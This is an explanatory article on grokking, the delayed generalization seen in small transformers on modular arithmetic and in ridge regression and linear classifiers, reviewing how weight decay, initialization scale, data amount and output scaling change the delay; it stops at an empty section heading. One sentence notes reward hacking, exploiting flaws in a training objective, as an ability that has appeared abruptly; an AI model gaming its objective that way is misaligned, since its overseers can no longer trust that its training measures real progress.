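# How Grokking Depends on Training Settings, and Whether It Is Evidence About Frontier Training Runs

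## What grokking is and how it was found

Grokking is delayed generalization in the training of neural networks. A network learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly while still failing on examples outside the training set. Much later, with no change to the data or the training procedure, it begins to get those other examples right too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022 in small networks learning tables of modular arithmetic, and other groups have since reproduced it. Those groups have also found that changing ordinary training settings, such as the weight decay, starting weights, amount of data or optimizer, can lengthen, shorten or remove the delay.

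### The parts of a training run

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In most of the tasks below, the output is a probability for each possible answer. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a measure of error on the training data. The usual loss for these tasks is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer gets the highest probability. Researchers also track loss and accuracy on held-out data (called test or validation data in papers), which the network is never trained on.

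Many sets of weights can fit the same training data. A memorizing solution gets only the training examples right, while a generalizing solution also gets unseen examples right. In grokking, a network reaches a memorizing solution early in training and a generalizing one late.

Training proceeds in steps. Each step takes a batch of training examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest), and moves the weights the opposite way by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through all the training data, so if every batch contains the whole training set, each step is one epoch.

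The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice in this literature, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients ($\hat m$) and one of their squares ($\hat v$), and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore still move at a decent pace. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the AdamW update for a weight $w$ is

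$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}} - \eta\lambda w,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back Adam. With $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 1$, common values in grokking experiments, the last term removes 0.1% of each weight per step, so a weight that no gradient pushed back up would fall to 37% of its size in a thousand steps. The overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, is the weight norm.

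### The 2022 experiment

The discovery was an accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the OpenAI team was training a small network to add numbers modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. The network had memorized its examples and was getting nowhere on the others. Then the team member in charge of the run went on vacation and forgot to stop it, and at some point during the absence the network became accurate on the held-out sums. The team took the name from Robert Heinlein's science fiction, where to grok something is to understand it so thoroughly that one becomes part of it. (It is a loaded name for a feature of two curves, and "delayed generalization" would do as well.)

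Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) then studied the effect systematically in *Grokking*. Their tasks were tables of the form $a \circ b = c$, with some entries missing. The best-known example is division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. One half is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so it can learn any structure only from the equations. It was a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights outside its input and output tables.

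The model trained on a randomly chosen half of the division table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than $10^3$ steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose until $10^5$ steps and came close to perfect only near $10^6$, about a thousand times later than training accuracy. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, $10^6$ steps is roughly 110,000 passes over the training data.

This curve, which most introductions to grokking reproduce, comes from a run with unusual settings. Most of the paper's experiments used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped after $10^5$ steps. For this run, Power and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay and trained for $10^6$ steps because, according to their appendix, they wanted to emphasize how late generalization can begin. The thousandfold gap is therefore a poor guide to how long grokking usually takes. It is also unclear why the network moved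 away from its memorizing solution without weight decay to shrink the weights. One candidate explanation is the slingshot, a repeating cycle of weight growth and loss spikes under optimizers like Adam.

### What changed when the settings changed

In the same paper, Power and colleagues ran the first tests of how grokking depends on training settings. For most of these tests, they used a different table, which gives the result of composing any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. They measured how high held-out accuracy got within $10^5$ steps as they varied the training fraction (the share of the table they trained on).

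Weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most other interventions. Pulling the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero also helped, but less. The researchers concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. Noise from small batches, or from random numbers added to the weights or their updates, helped too. Some generalization occurred even without noise or weight decay, provided the training fraction was high. The learning rate had to fall within a range about one order of magnitude wide.

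All of these variants reached 100% training accuracy within $10^3$ to $10^4$ steps, so the settings changed generalization but had little effect on the ability to fit the data. The network had enough spare capacity to fit its examples without learning the true rule. When the team assigned wrong answers to as many as 1,000 training equations, the network still fitted all of them, and generalization suffered only a little.

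To test the effect of the amount of data, they measured training time directly, using seven random seeds (independent draws of the random choices in a run) at each training fraction and a longer limit of $5 \times 10^5$ steps. When they trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, each 1% of data removed increased the median number of steps to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. If 1% means one percentage point of the table, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the number of steps by between five and eight. The time to fit the training data stayed between $10^3$ and $10^4$ steps throughout, and if anything fell as they removed data. At larger training fractions, the training and held-out accuracy curves ran close together. A long gap between them was typical only near the smallest amount of data from which the network generalized within the step limit, which later work calls the critical dataset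 size.

Generalization also depended on the task. Networks generally needed less data for tables in which $a \circ b$ equals $b \circ a$ than for closely related tables without that symmetry. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized within the limit, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Because these tests stopped at $10^5$ steps, they cannot distinguish a network that would never generalize from one that would have done so at step 200,000. The headline division run would have counted as a near-total failure under that limit.

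### Whether, how late and how abruptly

The usual measure of lateness is the grokking delay, the number of steps between reaching high training accuracy and reaching high held-out accuracy. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, put both thresholds at 99%:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}}.$$

In their reference run, a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table, training accuracy had passed the threshold by step 1,000 and held-out accuracy passed it at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. (They describe held-out accuracy in between as near chance, but it sat at about 20%, and guessing among 97 answers would give 1%.)

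The delay can be measured only if the network generalizes before the run ends, and runs with the same settings can differ in whether that happens. Manir and Rupa repeated this configuration with five random seeds. Four runs generalized, with delays from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one had not generalized after 400,000. Their mean delay of 72,000 steps covers only the four runs that generalized. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) sets the delay to zero when high held-out accuracy comes no later than high training accuracy, and treats that case as immediate generalization with no grokking. A setting that "removes grokking" may therefore make the network generalize from the start or keep it from ever generalizing.

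Abruptness is a separate matter again. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted the same S-shaped curve to training and held-out accuracy,

$$A(t) = a\,\mathrm{Erf}\big(s\,(t - t^*)\big) + b,$$

where Erf is the error function, $t^*$ is the midpoint of the rise and $s$ its steepness. The relative gap is then $t^*_{\text{held-out}}/t^*_{\text{train}} - 1$, and the relative sharpness is $s_{\text{held-out}}/s_{\text{train}}$. They varied the gap in a linear model and in a small network that learned whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In both, a longer gap went with a gentler rise. Two toy settings don't make a law, but they are enough to break the habit of treating "late" and "sudden" as one property.

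### How the plot makes the jump

The headline figure of 2022 plots time on a logarithmic axis, which gives every factor of ten the same width. This makes the rise in held-out accuracy from almost nothing to almost perfect, between $10^5$ and $10^6$ steps, look sudden after a long flat stretch. But the rise takes up 900,000 of the run's million steps, and on an ordinary axis the flat part would fill only the first tenth of the figure. Other runs look different on an ordinary axis, and some are fairly quick. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) plots a typical example this way. Training accuracy is near perfect within 1,000 epochs, while held-out accuracy stagnates until about 4,000 and then climbs until about 8,000, so the climb lasts longer than the wait before it.

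The accuracy threshold matters less in the clearest cases and a good deal in others. It hardly affects the measured time of memorization. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares dating memorization by 99% training accuracy with dating it by a training loss under 0.01, and the median difference is 80 steps. The choice matters more for held-out accuracy, which can oscillate. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) counts a run as generalizing only once accuracy has stayed at about 98% or more for three evaluations in a row. On a task with nested brackets, one wildly oscillating run met that standard only at step 11,900, and it was the main reason a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ came out slower on average than $10^{-3}$. A lower threshold may make sense when a task has only two possible answers, so that guessing scores 50%. *A Pre-Training Analogue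 of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses 80% for choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair.

The choice of accuracy over loss goes deeper, since it can manufacture a jump where there is none. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked with a linear model that predicts a number, and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error fell below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Accuracy is then a fixed function of the loss $L$:

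$$A = \mathrm{Erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L}}\right).$$

Accuracy is about 10% when the loss is 64 times the tolerance and about 95% when it is a quarter of the tolerance. So if the loss falls smoothly through many orders of magnitude, accuracy stays flat, rises sharply as the loss passes $\epsilon$, and flattens again, even though the model doesn't change abruptly at that point. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of another regression task in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They plotted one run with several tolerances and got apparent grokking for some and none for others, although training loss and held-out loss had fallen together throughout.

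In modular arithmetic, the delay appears in loss as well as accuracy. In the division run of Power and colleagues, held-out loss rose from about step $10^2$ to about step $10^5$ before falling, so training and held-out loss did diverge. In the modular arithmetic run that Kumar and colleagues analyze, training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs, when training loss was near 0.06. Held-out loss fell below that level between 3,000 and 4,000 epochs, which is when held-out accuracy rose. Much of the suddenness, however, is to be expected from any measure that, like accuracy, gives no credit for an almost-right answer.

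Measurements inside the network support the same conclusion. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. It represents numbers as rotations of a circle, at five main frequencies, and adds the angles. They then deleted those five frequencies from the network's outputs at points throughout the run and measured how much the training loss rose. Up to epoch 1,400, the network was memorizing. From 1,400 to 9,400, the deletion raised training loss more and more, which means the network was coming to rely on the rotations even on its training data, while held-out loss stayed flat. Held-out loss dropped only between 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked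 a different quantity, roughly the number of independent directions that a network's table of input symbols uses, and found it still falling tens of thousands of steps after held-out accuracy had risen. In small networks without attention layers, its value when accuracy jumped was three to five times its final value.

Nanda and colleagues present grokking as a case study of emergence, the appearance of qualitatively new abilities as models grow or train for longer. They mention reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training objective) among the abilities that have appeared abruptly. Researchers disagree about whether a small network's late jump is evidence about much larger training runs. The answer depends heavily on which settings produce the jump and how closely they resemble those that large developers use.

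## Delayed generalization in ridge regression, where it can be calculated

The networks in the original grokking experiments are too complicated to solve on paper. Linear models also generalize late under some settings, and one can calculate their delay directly from those settings.

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Ridge regression fits such a model by minimizing its squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With $n$ training examples, each a list $x_i$ of $m$ features with a correct answer $y_i$, the quantity to minimize is

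$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Statisticians usually solve for the best $\theta$ in a single calculation. Gradient descent gets there in many small steps, which gives a training curve to study. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\theta$, so each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of every weight, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, then, the ridge penalty is weight decay.

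In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that this procedure can fit its training data early, predict badly for a long time, and eventually generalize. They describe their proof as the first to cover all three stages. In their set-up, a linear rule with fixed weights $\theta^*$ generates the correct answers without noise. The model starts from random weights with variance $\nu^2$ and has more features than examples.

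### Why part of the weights lags behind

Suppose there are two features and one training example, whose second feature is zero. The second weight has no effect on the error for that example, so the error gradient never changes it. That weight's random initial value will corrupt predictions for new inputs whose second feature is nonzero.

The same thing happens at scale. The error gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so $n$ examples can move the weights in at most $n$ independent directions. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, that leaves 900 perpendicular directions in which the error gradient is exactly zero. Split the weights accordingly into $\theta_{\text{data}}$, which the examples correct, and $\theta_{\text{rest}}$, which they don't. Only weight decay acts on the second part:

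$$\theta_{\text{rest}}(t)=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_{\text{rest}}(0).$$

If $\eta\lambda=10^{-4}$, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The remaining error in $\theta_{\text{data}}$ is multiplied by at most $1-\eta s/n-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $s$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ and $X$ is the matrix of training inputs. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the data constrain the direction they constrain least. When $s/n$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the model fits its training examples long before decay removes the random values left in $\theta_{\text{rest}}$. Those values affect held-out loss but not training loss.

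### The bounds, and a worked case

Let $t_1$ be the last step at which training loss is at least $\epsilon$, and $t_2$ the first step at which held-out loss is down to $c$, for some $c\ge\epsilon$. The theorem states that, with high probability,

$$t_1\le\frac{n}{2\eta s}\ln\frac{6b^2\|\theta(0)\|^2}{\epsilon},\qquad t_2\ge\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\big(\sqrt{c/\kappa}+\|\theta^*\|\big)^2}.$$

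Here $b$ is an upper limit on the length of an input's feature vector, and $\kappa$ measures how much new inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least. Up to logarithmic factors, fitting takes about $n/(\eta s)$ steps and generalization about $1/(\eta\lambda)$. Because $\lambda$ appears only in the second bound, weak enough weight decay makes the delay arbitrarily long. The theorem also guarantees that held-out loss eventually falls to $\epsilon$, given enough examples and a small enough $\lambda$.

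In their experiments, Xu and colleagues use 100 examples and 1,000 features by default, with $\lambda=10^{-4}$, $\eta=1$, $\nu^2=1$, a target $\theta^*$ of length 1, and 0.01 as the threshold for both losses. They draw each feature from a normal distribution with variance $1/m$. The bounds then simplify to

$$t_1\le\frac{n\ln(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta s},\qquad t_2\ge\frac{\ln\big((m-n)\nu^2/(8m\epsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}.$$

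For random inputs of this kind, $s$ is close to $(1-\sqrt{n/m})^2=(1-0.316)^2\approx0.468$. Putting in the numbers gives

$$t_1\le\frac{100\times\ln(1{,}400{,}000)}{2\times0.468}\approx\frac{1{,}415}{0.935}\approx1{,}513,$$

$$t_2\ge\frac{\ln(11.25)}{2.02\times10^{-4}}\approx\frac{2.420}{0.000202}\approx11{,}982.$$

So the model fits within about 1,500 steps and cannot generalize before about 12,000. The true gap is wider because both bounds are loose. Training loss starts near 0.5 and shrinks by at least 0.93% per step, so it falls below 0.01 within about 420 steps. Held-out loss is then about 0.9, because 900 of the 1,000 directions still hold their starting values. It shrinks by 0.02% per step, so it takes roughly 23,000 steps to reach 0.01.

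In this example, a model that answers zero to every input has a held-out loss of $\|\theta^*\|^2/m=0.001$, a tenth of the threshold. The trained model therefore counts as generalizing once it has lost enough of its random starting weights, whether or not it has learned anything about the target. It learns little, because a hundred examples determine only about a tenth of the squared length of $\theta^*$. Its held-out loss ends near 0.0009, 10% lower than that of always answering zero. The calculation of the delay still holds, but the delay is almost entirely the time training takes to remove the noise in the starting weights.

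The general theorem also covers cases where the model must learn the target to pass, provided inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. But with the constants in the proof, a threshold of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the worked case would need more than a billion examples before the guarantee of eventual generalization applied.

### What each setting does

Changing one setting at a time in the worked case moves the two bounds as follows.

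| Change from the default | Fits by step | Cannot generalize before step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 11,982 |
| Decay ten times weaker | 1,513 | 119,820 |
| Initial variance ten times larger | 1,760 | 23,381 |
| 50 examples instead of 100 | 587 | 12,250 |
| Learning rate halved | 3,027 | 23,964 |

Weight decay has by far the largest effect, since $t_2$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Both times grow with the logarithm of the initial variance, but increasing the variance adds far more steps to $t_2$, which depends on the slower rate. Changing the learning rate scales both times by the same factor. Adding features has little effect on either. Xu and colleagues did not vary the learning rate in their experiments, but the measured times closely followed the bounds for the other settings.

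Starting every weight at zero removes the delay. No random starting values are left over, so gradient descent goes straight to the smallest weights that fit the data. A randomly started model ends up at the same weights if its weight decay is weak.

In ridge regression, fewer examples lengthen the delay mainly because the model fits them sooner, but in the transformers Power and colleagues studied, the delay grew because generalization came much later. The ridge regression model does not include the cause of that later generalization.

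Xu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks. A two-layer network responded to the settings in qualitatively the same way, but its target was the zero function, so this too was a test of forgetting. A second network, with a frozen random hidden layer, was trained to match a single artificial neuron. Larger starting weights did not delay this network's generalization much, but they raised its held-out loss before it generalized.

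The proof requires a target that the model can represent exactly and a small $\lambda$, because strong weight decay can keep the weights so close to zero that even the training loss stays above its threshold. If the model cannot represent the target exactly, a very small $\lambda$ may prevent generalization entirely, and the proof technique does not give a setting that guarantees grokking. No theorem covers noisy answers, but experimental runs with added noise still grokked, and the amount of noise made little difference to the timing.

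Held-out loss falls smoothly in this model. The familiar flat stretch appears only in accuracy, because of the threshold effect that Levi and colleagues described.

### What the delay does not require

The ridge regression model has no hidden layers, its features never change, and a single update rule describes the whole run. A long delay before generalization can therefore occur without depth, feature learning or a new internal algorithm. It can also occur without gradient descent on weights. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict from the similarity between inputs, and finds that adding irrelevant input dimensions can lengthen the delay.

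More can happen in transformers than in ridge regression. Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of theirs and found a specific algorithm forming, which the late rise in accuracy alone could not have established.

A closer match between theory and timing would not settle the matter either. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, refines the ridge mechanism by dividing the untouched directions in two. Some affect predictions on new inputs and some affect no predictions at all, and only the first kind can delay generalization. Enlarging just that part of the weights leaves every training prediction unchanged and lengthens the wait by the logarithm of the enlargement, which Kim confirmed in a synthetic model. Kim also adds momentum, which carries a fraction $\beta$ of each update over into the next. The wait becomes approximately

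$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\text{initial size of that part}}{\text{size at which it stops mattering}}.$$

Momentum at the common value $\beta=0.9$ shortens the delay before generalization tenfold, but only if the penalty enters through the gradient. Momentum does not speed up decay that is applied directly to the weights.

When Kim trained a network on modular addition, the delay followed the $1/(\eta\lambda)$ scaling almost exactly, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes where the theory predicts 1. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features and models that learn their features share this scaling, so the result cannot distinguish the linear account from feature learning. The scaling also holds only over a limited range in real networks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 on a modular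 task cut the time to generalization from 12,700 steps to 2,100, but no run generalized at 0.01 and only three in ten did at 2. Kim also lists several things the mechanism does not explain, including grokking without weight decay.

### Delay without weight decay

With more features than examples and no decay, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ never shrinks and the model never fully generalizes. With fewer features than examples, the data constrain every direction, but possibly some of them only weakly. Levi and colleagues calculated what happens then. Let $r$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. For $r<1$ and no decay, the delay is approximately

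$$\Delta t\approx\frac{\ln\big(1/(1-\sqrt r)\big)}{2\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 40 steps for $r=0.1$, 700 for $r=0.5$ and 56,000 for $r=0.9$. The delay grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1, the point where the model has just enough weights to fit any set of answers, because the training inputs barely vary in some directions. Errors in those directions add almost nothing to training loss and produce almost no gradient, but they count in full on new inputs. Above $r=1$, held-out loss gets stuck at a fraction $1-1/r$ of its starting value. With ten times as many features as examples, that fraction is 0.9, the same level held-out loss was at in the worked case before weight decay lowered it.

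Weight decay can also delay generalization or prevent it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a classifier with one weak but perfectly reliable feature and many irrelevant ones. The model uses the reliable feature through a product of two weights, so it learns that feature slowly when both weights start small. Meanwhile, it quickly fits much of the training data using the irrelevant features. With 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features and a reliable feature of strength 0.01, the model reached 95% held-out accuracy late without any decay, and never reached it with a decay of $10^{-3}$. The paper's theory puts the cutoff for this case at a decay of about $1.7\times10^{-4}$. Below the cutoff, more decay makes the wait longer, and above it the model never reaches 95%. Because there are more examples than features, training leaves no part of the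 weights untouched for decay to shrink, so decay mainly holds back the weight on the reliable feature. Whether decay shortens or lengthens the delay therefore depends on which part of learning is slow.

Classification also has a critical point, where the number of noise dimensions is half the number of examples. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) trained a linear classifier, again without weight decay, on two groups of points that differ along one axis and have random noise along all the others. Above the critical point, the noise alone can almost surely separate the two training groups in large datasets, and the classifier permanently relies on it in part. Below it, the weights on the noise stop growing at some finite size while the weight on the true axis keeps growing, so the classifier eventually generalizes perfectly. Just below the critical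 point, the noise weights grow very large before they stop. If the noise is also strong, they reach that size quickly, and the weight on the true axis, which grows only with the logarithm of time, can take arbitrarily long to outweigh them.

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points of this kind, where a memorizing solution is about to become stable. The conjecture fits the transformer experiments, in which long delays were typical only when there was barely enough data to generalize, but it does not hold for every linear model. The worked ridge case has ten times as many features as examples, which is far from the edge at $r=1$, and its delay comes from weak weight decay. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find a delay with neither weight decay nor a nearby threshold. Their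 classifier has a constant offset as well as weights, and its two classes are separated by a fixed margin. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these examples, they push the offset away from its correct value of zero, which shifts the boundary. The offset settles at a fixed size while the weights keep growing with the logarithm of time, so the boundary returns to the right place very slowly.

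## Initialization scale

In ridge regression, larger starting weights lengthen the delay only modestly. In a network with hidden layers, they can matter much more because they also affect which solution training finds first and how much the hidden layers learn.

Before training, software fills a network with random weights, using a standard rule for their size in each layer. The initialization scale $\alpha$ is a factor that multiplies all of these weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) defines it as $\alpha=w/w_0$, where $w_0$ is the weight norm under the default rule of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and $w$ is the norm after the multiplication.

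The initialization scale describes the weights only at step zero, whereas the weight norm changes during training. When Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 from standard starting weights, the norm rose while the network memorized, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Output scaling multiplies the network's output by a constant $g$ without changing the weights.

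Larger weights do produce larger outputs, though. In a simple network with $L$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$:

$$f(c\theta,x)=c^L f(\theta,x).$$

Tripling the weights of a two-layer network therefore makes its outputs nine times larger. Networks with this property are called homogeneous.

### Loss at a fixed weight norm

*Omnigrok* starts from two curves, which plot training loss and held-out loss against weight norm. For each norm, Liu and colleagues look for the weights with the lowest training loss, then measure the held-out loss of those same weights. In practice, they train as usual and rescale the weights to the chosen norm after every step. The training curve is L-shaped, high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, and near zero at all larger ones. The held-out curve is U-shaped, with its minimum in a band of intermediate norms.

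To the right of that band, training loss is low and held-out loss is high. A network that starts there quickly reaches a nearby memorizing solution and stops, because the training loss has almost no gradient left. If weight decay or something else shrinks the weights, the network drifts slowly into the band and generalizes late. On this account, the delay is the time the network takes to reach the band, which grows with the logarithm of the starting norm and falls with stronger decay. A network that starts inside the band or slightly below it does not have this delay.

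Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small "student" network that learned to reproduce the outputs of a second, randomly initialized "teacher" network. Both had two hidden layers of 100 units. The student trained on 100 examples for $10^5$ steps, and a prediction counted as correct if its error was below 0.01. The training curve flattened near $\alpha=1$, and the held-out curve reached its minimum near the same value. With the starting weights halved ($\alpha=0.5$), the student generalized quickly with weight decay of 0, 0.03 or 1. With the starting weights doubled ($\alpha=2$), it never generalized without decay, grokked with a decay of 0.03, and generalized faster with a decay of 1.

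It is less clear why the held-out curve should be U-shaped at all. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out that halving every weight of a homogeneous classifier shrinks all its outputs by the same factor, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. Any classifier that the network can represent at one norm, it can also represent at every other norm. The U shape must then come from where training leads at each norm, since it cannot come from what a network of that norm is able to express. (The objection has less force for the student network, which is not homogeneous and has to match exact numbers.)

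### Inducing grokking on ordinary tasks

Standard tasks don't normally grok. Liu and colleagues made three of them do so by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training data.

The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and a three-layer network with enlarged starting weights (a scale of 9 in one set of runs). The network fitted the training images quickly, but its held-out accuracy rose much later. Reducing the data mattered because more data widens the range of weight norms that generalize well, so with enough images even a network with large starting weights generalizes without much delay.

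The second task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. With 1,000 reviews, a scale of 6 and a weight decay of 1, the LSTM fitted its training reviews within $10^2$ steps but began to generalize only around step $10^3$. Generalization improved more gradually than on MNIST. At standard scale the LSTM generalized early, but that run had no weight decay, so the two runs differed in both settings.

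In the third experiment, a network predicted how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons, with weight decay set to zero throughout. With 200 training molecules and a scale of 3, held-out loss dropped sharply around step $10^4$, while at standard scale there was no such delay. This is the cleanest comparison of the three, but it fits the travel-time explanation least well, because nothing explicitly shrank the weights. Liu and colleagues infer that the training procedure itself must favor the better solutions.

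All three delays occurred only when the weights were large and data was scarce. With plenty of reviews or molecules, the training and held-out curves had similar shapes, and Liu and colleagues concluded that enlarging the weights could not produce grokking with that much data.

### Why arithmetic groks at the standard scale

Networks can grok modular arithmetic without enlarged initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much the network has to learn about its inputs. A network for addition represents each number by a list of adjustable values, which start out random. While they stay random, the later layers have to learn the answer for each pair separately, on the order of $p^2$ cases for $p$ numbers. Once the values reflect the order of the numbers, there are only about $p$ different cases, which the network can learn with much smaller weights. A starting norm that suits the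 random representation is therefore too large for the ordered one, and the network behaves as if its weights had been deliberately enlarged.

To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a small addition network on fixed representations that blended random values with properly ordered ones in varying proportions. Training loss hardly depended on the blend, while held-out loss depended on it strongly. The training loss therefore provides only a weak gradient toward the good representation, so the network takes a long time to reach it. For MNIST they blended the raw images with ideal ones, in which every pixel of a "2" had the value 2. Neither loss depended much on the blend, because raw pixels are already a decent representation. A better representation raises accuracy from perhaps 95% to 100% on MNIST, and from chance to 100% in arithmetic.

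Liu and colleagues tried the remedy this explanation suggests. They started the transformer for addition modulo 113 at a scale of 0.8 and held its norm at that value throughout training. Training and held-out accuracy then rose almost together.

However, a small norm is not always best. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 with a constant norm and no weight decay. The networks generalized when they started at a scale of 8, but not at 1 or 50. Their last layer started at zero, so these scales are not directly comparable with the 0.8 above, but the best norm depends on how one sets up the network.

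### Lazy and rich training

A second account also attributes grokking to large starting weights, but explains the effect by how far a network has to move its weights to fit the training data. In a homogeneous network with $L$ layers, starting weights $c$ times larger make the output $c^{L-1}$ times more sensitive to a given change in the weights. The change needed to fit the data is therefore $c^{L-1}$ times smaller, and because the weights themselves are $c$ times larger, the relative change is $c^L$ times smaller. For example, a two-layer network at ten times the standard scale can fit its data with about a hundredth of the usual relative change.

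When the weights move that little, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights $w_0$ describes the network well:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is a linear model. Its features are the entries of $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$, one for each weight, and the random initialization fixes them. This kind of training is called lazy. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features, so the hidden layers can adapt to the task. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the distinction first came from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, and later work found analogous behavior in finite ones.

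Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its data lazily and only later learns better features. They give three conditions for this. The initial features must suit the task poorly, since otherwise the lazy solution would already generalize. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and held-out loss fall together. Training must also start out lazy, so that feature learning comes late.

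Kumar and colleagues' main example is a regression task in which the correct answer is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The initial features of their two-layer network strongly favor linear functions, which are useless here. With inputs of $D$ dimensions, a model with those fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that learns its features can generalize from about $D$. Between those two amounts of data, a network can generalize only by learning features. They trained in this range by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Training first pushed the network toward fitting the data with linear functions, which raised its held-out loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to line up with the hidden direction, and held-out loss fell.

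They then varied the conditions one at a time:

- With 50 training examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalized at once.
- In a variant with artificial answers, the network generalized immediately when the initial features fitted the answers very well, grokked when they fitted them moderately badly, and never generalized when they fitted them worst.
- A larger output scale $g$ lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it.

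The last test matters most for initialization scale. Since outputs grow with the square of the weights in a two-layer network, the lazy account implies that dividing the output by nine can undo a tripling of the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues found roughly this. The distance the weights moved, relative to their size, and the final held-out loss both depended on the product $\alpha^2 g$. They also divided the learning rate by $g^2$, because changing $g$ would otherwise speed up or slow down early training. *Position* (2025) generalizes this by treating the size of the weights relative to the size of the target as the controlling quantity. Enlarging the target then has the same effect as shrinking the starting weights.

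Kumar and colleagues also retested the networks in *Omnigrok*. When they kept the enlarged weights on MNIST and lowered only the output scale $g$, the delay shrank steadily until it disappeared at $g=0.0001$. Lowering $g$ also removed the delay in the student network with doubled weights. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, grokking had almost vanished at $g=0.15$. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 at $g=0.5$ removed the delay in that transformer, and raising $g$ to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues speculate that weight decay ends lazy training sooner by forcing the features to change.

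Kumar and colleagues' account is weakest for the transformer, which still grokked even though its training loss departed from the straight-line approximation early on. They therefore describe the move from lazy to rich training as sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization.

### When the switch happens

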